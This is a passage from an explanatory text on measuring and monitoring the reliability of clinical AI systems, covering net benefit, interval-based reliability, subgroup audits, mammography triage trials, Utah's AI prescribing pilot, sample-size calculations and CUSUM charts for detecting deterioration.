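Whether a PPV of 22.5% is good enough depends on what a false alert costs compared with a missed event. Suppose the hospital's doctors, nurses and patients agree that catching one deteriorating patient is worth up to four false alerts, counting the nurses' time and the attention taken from other patients. That is the same as saying that a nurse should go to the bedside if the risk is at least one in five, so the threshold probability t is 20%. Net benefit puts both kinds of result on one scale:

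net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t ÷ (1 − t) is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter. In one month, the ward alert has a net benefit of 24/1,000 − 76/1,000 × 1/4 = 0.005, equivalent to five correct alerts per 1,000 stays with no false ones. The net benefit of having no alert is 0. The net benefit of sending a nurse urgently to every patient is 40/1,000 − 960/1,000 × 1/4 = −0.2.

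Net benefit is positive when the number of correct alerts exceeds the number of false alerts multiplied by t ÷ (1 − t), which rearranges to PPV > t. The alert therefore needs a PPV above 20%. By the same reasoning, the event rate among unflagged patients must be below 20%; otherwise the nurses should visit them too. The actual rate is 1.8% (16 in 900).

Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before the analysis, in consultation with clinicians and patients. The Palma researchers instead chose the one that maximised sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this kind of statistical optimum because it treats the two as equally important.

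Net benefit can also show that a calibration error is harmless. The heart attack model overstated high risks, but a patient with a true risk of 30% would probably get the same care if the model predicted 45%. The model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where risk is more likely to affect decisions, and it had a positive net benefit at every threshold below 44%.

### Reliable, unreliable or unknown

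Once the hospital has set a requirement, it can classify each cell by its 95% interval. The system is reliable in a cell if the lower limit is above the requirement, unreliable if the upper limit is below it, and of unknown reliability otherwise. At a requirement of 20%, the ward alert is reliable in general medicine, where the interval starts at 25%, and unreliable in oncology, where it ends at 17%. Its reliability in surgery is unknown because the interval runs from 19% to 26%.

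With four false alerts offsetting one correct alert, the year's alerts in general medicine have a net value of 168 − 432/4 = 60 correct alerts. Surgery adds 15 and oncology takes away 15, so the hospital's total is 60. Switching off the oncology alerts would raise it to 75.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* against basing such decisions on intervals. They say that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain it is. They imagine a study of 600 men in which a model would spare 9 in every 100 a prostate biopsy, after allowing for the cancers it would miss. At a threshold of 10%, the interval for the model's benefit over biopsying everyone still includes zero, and a study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of excluding zero. Doctors who waited for that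 study would carry out unnecessary biopsies in the meantime. Vickers and colleagues would use the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data.

This is a good argument against switching off the surgical alerts. Their estimated benefit is positive, and a nurse checks each patient before anyone acts, so the hospital should keep them running and keep recording outcomes. The argument is weaker when deciding whether to remove a human check. Keeping the check is also an option, its cost is usually known, and removing it makes the system's errors harder to see. It is therefore reasonable to require the lower limit to exceed the threshold before removing the check.

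### Searching many cells for failures

The more cells a site examines, the more likely it is to find one that looks unreliable by chance. Suppose the hospital divides its alerts into 20 cells and the true PPV in each is 20%. Each cell has about a 2.5% chance of an upper limit below 20%, so the chance that at least one looks unreliable is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Cells can also look reliable by chance.

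The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of cells. With 20 cells, each would need a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one. The upper limit for oncology would rise from 17% to 21%, and its result would change from unreliable to unknown. If the hospital had planned to compare only the three departments, oncology would still be unreliable after the correction, with an upper limit of 18%.

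The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. For each cell, the site calculates a p-value, here the chance of so few correct alerts if the true PPV were 20%. It ranks the p-values of all m cells from smallest to largest. The p-value ranked k passes if it is at most q × k/m, where q is the share of false findings the site will accept on average. The site reports every cell up to the last one that passes. With 20 cells and q at 10%, the smallest p-value passes if it is at most 0.005. Oncology's p-value is about 0.003, so the hospital would report that cell. This correction suits a list of cells to investigate, where one false entry does little harm.

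Checking patterns on a second set of cases gives further protection against false ones. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) searched for patterns in a language model's errors. They shuffled the errors at random, so that any pattern they found was false, and repeated this 50,000 times. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction alone, about 5% to 7% of the runs reported at least one false pattern. When the pattern also had to recur in held-out examples, the rate fell to about 1.5%.

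These safeguards make real failures easier to miss. Repantis and colleagues also simulated their search procedure on samples of 115 to 160 examples. When the error rate was 15 percentage points higher in one group, the procedure confirmed the difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends that subgroup audits report their statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, alongside any correction.

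Reviewers often search less formally, choosing which cases to check next based on the errors they have just found. If they recalculate an ordinary p-value after every case, they are certain to find a "significant" failure eventually, even in a sound system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the p-value with a running bet. Suppose an assistant that answers staff questions has to be right 80% of the time in every sizeable group of questions, and a reviewer suspects that it is right only half the time in one group. The reviewer starts with a stake of 1 and draws questions at random from that group. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the assistant meets the standard in every group, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even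 if the reviewer switches groups or stops at will. Seven wrong answers in 14 would bring it to about 23, enough to conclude that some group fails. Finding no failure proves much less, unless the reviewer's search method would eventually have found a failure if there were one.

### Averages that hide a failing group

But a site that looks only at the total can miss a group for which the system is unreliable. The ward alert's overall PPV is reliably above 20%, yet nine out of ten oncology alerts are false. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same problem in models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease. The models predicted a range for each patient, constructed so that a chosen share of the ranges, such as 90%, would contain the true result. The ranges met the target overall but fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and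 target that the researchers checked. With a target of 90%, they contained the true result for only 83% of patients with high scores on a dementia severity scale.

The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points in groups defined by clinical risk and zero in groups defined by sex, age, education or race. A site that checked only demographic groups could have missed it. Severity of illness should be among the first divisions in a medical profile. The site should specify those divisions in advance so that it has to correct for only a few comparisons.

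### Deciding who acts

The hospital can now use the profile to decide how much the system does in each cell. A false alert does more harm if the system pages the emergency team directly than if it asks a nurse to look. Suppose the hospital accepts at most one false page for each correct one, so at least 50% of pages must be correct. In general medicine, 35 of the 50 alerts in the highest score band (70%) were correct.

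| Cell | PPV (95% interval) | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine, highest scores | 70% (56% to 81%) | Pages the emergency team |
| General medicine, other alerts | 24% (21% to 28%) | Asks a nurse to check the patient |
| Surgery | 22.5% (19% to 26%) | Asks a nurse, while the hospital collects more outcomes |
| Oncology | 10% (6% to 17%) | Runs silently |

If the hospital chose the highest band by looking for one that passed, it should test the band on new cases before removing the nurse's check.

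Most trials of such rules come from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The cells are usually score bands, and the researchers set one rule for all sites instead of deriving a separate rule from each site's profile.

The best evidence is for a rule that always keeps a person involved. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored as low-risk and two read the high-risk ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial established that the rate with AI was not higher than the rate without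 it by more than a set margin. Interval cancers are a valuable measure because they include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

AI can also be limited to requesting an extra review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a service in which the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for extra review. Radiologists recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. A simulation with a higher threshold flagged 896 mammograms and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The lower threshold took 449 more reviews and ten more recalls to find one more cancer, and a clinic could use net benefit to decide whether that is worthwhile.

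RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Verboom and colleagues tested letting the AI decide alone on cases chosen by a measure of its certainty. They set the limits on half of a collection of 41,469 past Dutch examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI was certain about 38% of examinations, and its AUROC was 0.96 for those and 0.87 for the rest. If radiologists had read only the uncertain ones, the rates of cancer detection and recall would have been almost the same as with two radiologists reading everything. Because this was a simulation on old records, it could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only the difficult cases.

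Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested an AI triage rule on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with its help. Separately, two radiologists read every examination without AI, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women. The AI-supported method found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without AI, and needed 64% fewer readings. But it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, which failed the trial's test for recalls.

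The AI had cleared 11 women whose cancers the radiologists found. Nine of them had been examined with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. Based on the reported workloads, the AI cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so it missed about 1 known cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations and 0.2 per 1,000 ordinary mammograms. The 95% intervals, 0.5 to 1.9 and 0.05 to 0.7, overlap slightly. A clinic with both kinds of machine would have reason to treat them as separate cells and test a lower cut-off for tomosynthesis.

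## How many outcomes are needed

After one month, the ward alert has flagged 24 of 40 events. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. If the hospital could repeat the month many times with the same true sensitivity, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, not for missing outcomes or wrong diagnoses. More records with the same faults would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

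Wilson's method, which produced the intervals in the earlier examples, calculates the limits as:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For planning, a simpler approximation is usually close enough:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error for the ward's 40 events is 15 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² = 369 events, which take just over nine months to collect. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many events, or about three years.

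For sensitivity, n is the number of events, regardless of how many patients the hospital treats. A report "based on 9,000 stays" may therefore seem more precise than it is, since only about 360 of those stays would count toward sensitivity. For specificity, n is the number of non-events, and the 960 from one month already bring the margin below 2 points. For PPV, n is the number of alerts, and a margin of 5 points takes 281 of them, or a little under three months. Where most cases are events, non-events are scarce and specificity is harder to measure.

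### When there are no errors

The planning formula doesn't work when a site finds no errors. With p at zero, the margin is also zero, which would mean that ten correct answers in a row prove the system never fails.

A better method starts from the chance of a clean record. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

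(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small error rates, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n. A site with no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. The exact calculation gives 299 cases for a 1% limit.

The 3/n rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Wilson's two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side and gives an upper limit of about 3.8/n for a clean record. After 146 correct referrals by India's eye-screening system, Wilson's upper limit on the true share of serious cases it fails to refer is 2.6%, while the 3/n rule gives about 2%.

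The site also has to count the right cases, which for missed events are the events themselves. If the ward alert caught all 40 events in a month, the hospital would have 40 cases without a miss, not 1,000, and the system could still be missing up to 7% of events.

To show an error rate below 1%, a site needs 299 cases if it allows no errors, 473 if it allows one, and 628 if it allows two. Good systems often fail the zero-error test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. A site that expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample and fix the permitted number of errors in advance, because extending the test after each failure makes it easier for a bad system to pass.

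### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues patients' first prescriptions for acne treatments. The pilot has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) gives the company's description of them. In the first stage, two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

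To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It is unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes them as roughly the next 500. The table gives the one-sided 95% limits for a perfect record, assuming one prescription per patient.

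| Patients with a perfect record | Serious adverse events could still affect up to | True agreement with physicians is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (stage one) | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 400 (stage two, if the 500 include stage one) | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 500 (stage two, if they do not) | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The limit on adverse events in stage one applies to the AI and the physicians together, because a physician can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it. Stage two is the first test of what happens when the AI prescribes alone. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 500 patients would be less than 1%. If it seriously harmed 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 61%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 patients without a serious adverse event.

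Side effects also take time to appear. Stage one lasts at least four weeks and stage two at least eight, so a patient who joins near the end of a stage may have used the treatment for only a few days when the company counts the results.

Chance also strongly affects whether a system meets the agreement target. If the company applied the target to one prescription from each of the first 100 patients, at least 95 would have to be acceptable. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass 29% of the time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A system with a true rate of exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five. If 95 of the 100 prescriptions were acceptable,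 the 95% interval would run from 89% to 98%.

The company's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. A 96% agreement rate over 10,000 cases would have a margin of error of only 0.4 percentage points. But those cases can reveal side effects only if patients used the recommended treatments and someone followed up with them. They also represent Utah's patients only if the two groups are similar.

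In the third stage, a 10% sample can easily miss uncommon mistakes. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 contained an error that caused no noticeable side effect, the sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time.

These limits are easier to accept for acne than for most conditions because the AI can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and the pilot excludes severe acne. Results from the same 500 patients would be poor evidence for letting an AI start people on blood thinners. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the pilot 12 months, so the final number of outcomes will depend on how many people sign up.

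In another Utah pilot, AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in those 250 would put the error rate for that class below 1.2%. If the pilot had required only 250 renewals in total, spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have 25, and its error rate could be as high as 11% even if physicians found no errors.

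### Calibration, AUROC and net benefit

The other measures in a reliability profile need their own calculations. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) sets out four criteria for models that predict whether an event will happen. For each measure, the site decides how precise the estimate should be and calculates how many cases that takes. It needs the largest of the four numbers to satisfy all the criteria.

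The first criterion concerns the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio:

N = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²)

N is the number of cases, φ is the expected event rate, and SE is the target standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. On the logarithmic scale, ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from the ideal of 1. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) derive the formula by approximating the standard error as √((1 − φ) ÷ O), where O is the number of observed events. They then replace O with its expected value, N × φ, and solve for N.

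In their example, half of the patients have the event and the target interval runs from about 0.905 to 1.105, which corresponds to an SE of 0.051. The study then needs 385 patients, of whom about 193 have the event. On the ward, φ is 0.04, and the same target gives:

N = 0.96 ÷ (0.04 × 0.051²) = 9,228 stays

About 369 of those stays would include an event, which happens to be the number needed to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. If the event occurred in only 4 stays per 1,000, the hospital would need about 383 events, only slightly more, but collecting them would take nearly 96,000 stays.

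The ward may not need that much precision. If the model predicts an average risk of 4% and the true rate is 4.4%, few decisions will change. An interval from 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio of observed to expected events would require 1,852 stays with 74 events, or less than two months. Riley and colleagues leave the target for this ratio to the user because a sensible choice depends on how common the event is.

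The second criterion concerns the calibration slope. For each patient, let L be the log-odds of the predicted risk and w be the predicted risk multiplied by one minus that risk. If A, B and C are the averages of w, w × L and w × L² across patients, and the model is well calibrated, then:

N = A ÷ [SE² × (A × C − B²)]

The expression in brackets is small when most predictions are similar. The slope of a line is hard to measure when all the points lie close together, so a model that gives nearly everybody the same risk needs many more cases. Riley and colleagues suggest an SE of at most 0.0765, which gives an interval about 0.3 wide.

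A recommended target for AUROC is a standard error of at most 0.0255, which gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.1 wide. The number of cases needed to reach this target depends on the event rate and the AUROC the site expects to find.

For the fourth criterion, net benefit, Riley and colleagues suggest having enough cases for the 95% interval to exclude zero, which is the net benefit of having no alert. The next table applies all four criteria to the ward, assuming an AUROC of about 0.8, roughly normal log-odds and, for net benefit, a threshold probability of 20%.

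| Measure | Target for the 95% interval | Stays | Events | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.905 to 1.105 | 9,228 | 369 | 9.2 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 wide | about 4,300 | about 170 | 4.3 |
| AUROC | 0.1 wide | about 1,960 | 78 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit | Lower limit above zero | about 3,600 | 144 | 3.6 |

The sample size target for net benefit gives the hospital only about a 50% chance of an interval that excludes zero, because the calculation assumes that the hospital's estimate will equal the true value, and about half the time it will be lower. For an 80% chance, the hospital would need about twice as many stays.

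The calibration slope often determines the required sample size because it needs more patients than the other measures to estimate precisely. Riley and colleagues' 2021 paper uses the example of a model that predicts when mechanical heart valves will fail, an event expected in 1.8% of patients. Estimating both calibration and AUROC precisely required 9,835 patients with 177 events, the number needed for the slope. Estimating net benefit at a threshold of 8% required 6,443 patients with 116 events.

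All these calculations rely on assumptions about results the site has not yet seen. Riley and colleagues suggest starting from the event rate and performance in the study that developed the model, but another site's figures can be badly wrong for the site being monitored. In the four-system study of Epic's sepsis model, 6.4% of encounters in Oregon involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. To collect 369 septic encounters, Oregon would need about 5,800 encounters and MetroHealth about 20,500. A site can run the model silently for a few weeks to measure its own event rate and distribution of scores, then repeat the calculation. Riley and colleagues' pmvalsampsize package for the statistics programs R and Stata does this in one line of code.

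### The rules of 100 and 200 events

Many researchers skip these calculations and use a rule of thumb, usually a minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which just under half of published validation studies had fewer than 100 events.

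Pavlou and colleagues trace one influential version of the 100-event rule to the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a set value, such as a difference of 0.1 in AUROC. Checking whether a hospital's predicted probabilities are right is a different task, and the same number of events may not be enough for it. Other researchers drew repeated samples from large datasets and recommended at least 100 events, preferably 200.

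With 100 events, the ward could estimate the alert's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, and the interval for its O:E ratio would run from about 0.83 to 1.21. With 200 events, the margin for sensitivity would be about 7 points. The number of events needed depends on the decision. If the hospital would switch off the alert only at a sensitivity below 40%, 100 events could be enough to decide.

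The number of events needed also varies with the model. Pavlou and colleagues calculated how many are needed for AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85 and event rates between 5% and 30%. A site would need between 60 and 170 events to get the standard error of the AUROC below 0.025, and between 40 and 280 to get the standard error of the calibration slope below 0.15. For a fixed number of events, the slope can be estimated more precisely when the model ranks patients well, because its predictions are more spread out.

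An SE of 0.15 gives an interval about 0.6 wide, so a perfectly calibrated model might get a slope anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. A test this imprecise could easily have failed to distinguish the heart attack model in the earlier example, which had a slope of 0.72, from a well-calibrated one. Riley and colleagues' target SE of 0.0765 is about half as large, so it needs nearly four times as many events. Most of the difference between the two papers' numbers for the slope comes from the choice of target SE.

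Calibration curves need still more data because the site has to estimate the event rate separately at different levels of risk. Riley and colleagues illustrated this by simulating 100 validation studies of a model that predicts deterioration among hospital patients with COVID-19. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events, and the outcomes were generated so that every predicted risk was correct. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital with only one of these curves could easily conclude that a correct model needed recalibration.

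A rule of thumb can also require more events than necessary. If reviewers have to adjudicate every outcome, collecting 200 events when 80 would be enough wastes their time.

### Detecting a fall in sensitivity

A site that monitors a system usually wants to know whether it has become worse. Suppose the ward alert's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. The hospital chooses the number of events so that its test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 60%, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The 80% is called the test's power.

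If 60% is a fixed standard, such as a figure in a contract, the number of events is:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.5. The multiplier 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, and 0.842 gives 80% power. The result is 151 events, or just under four months.

One month is far too short to detect a fall in sensitivity reliably. With 40 events, the hospital could conclude that sensitivity had fallen only if the system flagged 18 or fewer. If true sensitivity had fallen to 50%, the hospital would miss the fall about 68% of the time.

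Often the hospital knows the earlier sensitivity only from its own records, which are uncertain too. To compare two periods of equal length, it uses their average sensitivity, p̄:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

This gives 305 events in each period, or about 15 months in total. Smaller falls take much longer to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of events needed.

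| Fall in sensitivity | Events against a fixed standard | Events in each of two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 38 | 77 |
| 60% to 50% | 151 | 305 |
| 60% to 55% | 600 | 1,208 |

The hospital can't make up for a short first period by waiting longer afterwards. If it measured the original 60% on only 40 events, even unlimited later data would give it little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 50%. A good baseline is therefore worth collecting before a planned change.

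These numbers are for a single test at the end of the period, with different patients in each period. A hospital that tests every month needs a method that allows for repeated testing. Comparing two model versions on the same cases usually takes fewer events.

### How long sites would have to wait

The next table converts these numbers into waiting times. The last column covers both periods together.

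| Site | Events a month | Sensitivity to within 5 points | Fall from 60% to 50%, fixed standard | The same fall, comparing two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 10,000 stays a month | 400 | 4 weeks | 11 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| The ward alert's hospital, 1,000 stays | 40 | 9 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| Small hospital, 100 stays | 4 | 8 years | 3 years | 13 years |
| One of ten equal subgroups at the ward alert's hospital | 4 | 8 years | 3 years | 13 years |
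| The ward alert's hospital, if events occurred in 2 stays per 1,000 | 2 | 15 years | 6 years | 25 years |

Dividing a hospital into ten subgroups leaves each with only as much information as a hospital a tenth of the size. A test on the whole hospital could detect the fall in sensitivity in four months, but if sensitivity had fallen in only one subgroup, the test on that subgroup would take three years. Correcting for running ten tests at once would lengthen the wait further.

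Waits this long are impractical partly because the vendor may update the model in the meantime. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model four years after the first. The small hospital would need about eight years to measure sensitivity to within 5 points, so its figure might mix results from two versions.

A small site can still detect severe failures. A site with 100 stays and 4 events a month would take nine or ten months to collect the 38 events needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40%. It can estimate specificity much sooner, because the other 96 stays each month are non-events. To detect smaller falls in sensitivity, it will need data from other sites or signals that don't depend on events.

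### Cases that add little information

The calculations so far assume that the hospital learns every outcome. If reviewers check all the alerts but only a random tenth of the other stays, they will see all 288 of the flagged events in a year on the ward but only about 19 of the 192 missed ones. The margin for sensitivity is then about 11 points instead of 4, even though the ward still had 480 events. The hospital would get the same precision from 75 events if it knew every outcome. Reviewing a fifth of the unflagged stays would give the precision of about 140 events with every outcome known.

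Repeated cases from the same person also add less information than cases from different people. Suppose a patient with an unusual illness is admitted to the ward three times and deteriorates each time, and the system misses all three events for the same reason. The hospital records three misses, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence about how the system performs on other patients.

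If each person contributes m cases, the effective sample is:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are for cases from the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different people, and 1 if the system is always right for some people and always wrong for others.

For example, reviewers might mark 500 of an assistant's answers to staff questions, 20 for each of 25 users, and find that 90% are right. Some users ask harder questions than others, so whether one answer is right is correlated with whether the same user's other answers are. If that correlation, ρ, is 0.1, the effective sample is 500 ÷ 2.9, or about 172 answers. The margin of error is then 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all the answers were treated as independent.

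More answers from the same users would help very little. If the reviewers marked 100 answers from each of the 25 users, 2,500 in all, the effective sample would rise only to about 229, and it could never exceed 250 however many questions those users asked. If the reviewers instead marked one answer from each of 500 users, the effective sample would be 500. A site that can review only a fixed number of cases should therefore spread them over as many people as possible. Spreading them matters even more when a few people ask most of the questions, because the formula overstates the effective sample when people contribute unequally.

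A site can get a suitable interval without estimating ρ by using a cluster bootstrap. This method draws people at random from the records, with replacement, until the new sample has as many people as the original. Each draw adds all of a person's cases to the sample. The site calculates the rate in the new sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates as its interval. The method is unreliable if the records come from only a few people.

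Systems that rescore patients every hour produce far more scores than independent observations. A patient who stays for a week has 168 hourly scores, most of them based on nearly the same information as the score before. In the hourly analysis of Epic's sepsis model at Tufts, predictions far outnumbered patients, but only 1,049 hospitalisations involved sepsis, which limits how precisely sensitivity can be measured.

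The 3/n rule also assumes that cases are independent. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Utah's acne patients can get refills as well as first prescriptions. If 100 patients each received three prescriptions without a serious adverse event, treating the 300 prescriptions as independent would put the upper limit on the event rate at 1%. But a patient who tolerated the first tube of cream will probably tolerate the second, so the limit should stay close to the 3% that 100 patients support.

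## Testing for deterioration over time

The sample sizes in the previous section are for one test at the end of a fixed period, but a hospital that monitors an alert will want to test the results every month. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If sensitivity never changes and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

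The one-month test in the previous section is slightly stricter. It raises an alarm when 18 or fewer of 40 events are flagged. Its false-alarm rate is 3.9% a month, which gives a 38% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

With Bonferroni's correction for twelve tests, an alarm requires 15 or fewer flagged events, and the chance of a false alarm in a year falls to about 4%. But the correction also makes real deterioration harder to detect. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the chance of detecting the fall in any one month would be 8%, compared with 32% without the correction, and detection would take about 13 months on average instead of about 3.

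Monthly tests are slow to detect deterioration partly because each one uses only that month's data. If the system flagged 19 of 40 events in each of three consecutive months, no monthly test would raise an alarm. Yet the combined total would be 57 of 120, and a system with 60% sensitivity would flag that few or fewer less than 1% of the time.

### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factories. To use one on the ward, the hospital first chooses the sensitivity it considers normal, 60%, and the lower sensitivity it wants to detect, 50%. It then scores each event by the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 50% than at 60%:

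missed event: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = +0.223

caught event: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = −0.182

The hospital adds each score to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen limit. Here are the first eight events on an invented chart.

| Event | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.223 |
| 3 | Missed | 0.446 |
| 4 | Caught | 0.264 |
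| 5 | Missed | 0.487 |
| 6 | Caught | 0.305 |
| 7 | Caught | 0.122 |
| 8 | Caught | 0 |

Without the reset, a good year would push the sum far below zero, and a long run of misses would only bring it back to where it started. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the last zero before an alarm also gives an estimate of when the deterioration began. That date helps staff look for the cause.

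The choice of limit determines how long the hospital waits for each kind of alarm. At 60% sensitivity, the average score is −0.0201 per event, so the sum tends to stay near zero. At 50%, the average is +0.0204, so it tends to climb. For a limit h, Wald's approximation gives:

events until a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0201

events until detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0204

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a fall to 50% |
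|---|---|---|
| 2 | 218 events (5 months) | 56 events (1.4 months) |
| 3 | 799 events (20 months) | 100 events (2.5 months) |
| 4 | 2,463 events (62 months) | 148 events (3.7 months) |
| 5 | 7,073 events (177 months) | 196 events (4.9 months) |

Raising the limit from 2 to 4 makes false alarms about 11 times rarer but detection only 2.7 times slower. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general rule that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

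Wald's formula assumes that the sum lands exactly on the limit, but the sum usually goes slightly past it, so the real times are longer. Bourazas gives a correction by Siegmund, which adds 1.166 standard deviations of a single score to the limit. For the ward, the corrected times with a limit of 4 are about 79 months and 4.0 months. The correction is for normally distributed scores, so these figures are approximate too.

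Although the average time to a false alarm is 62 months, the chance of one in the first year is still roughly 18%, because a false alarm can come at almost any time.

How much the CUSUM chart improves on monthly tests depends on how rare false alarms have to be. The 18-event rule gives a false alarm after about 25 months on average and detects the fall in 3.1 months. A CUSUM with the same average time to a false alarm would detect it in 2.8 months, which hardly justifies the extra work. But if the hospital wants false alarms to be as rare as under the 15-event rule, the CUSUM detects the fall in 5.5 months instead of 13.

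### Choosing the limit and the size of the change

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, compare the average time to a false alarm with the error rate of an ordinary test. This average time has no standard value like the usual 5% error rate, because the consequences of an alarm differ from place to place. If investigating an alarm takes a nurse one afternoon, an alarm limit of 2 or 3 may be reasonable. A higher limit makes sense if the hospital would switch the system off during the investigation.

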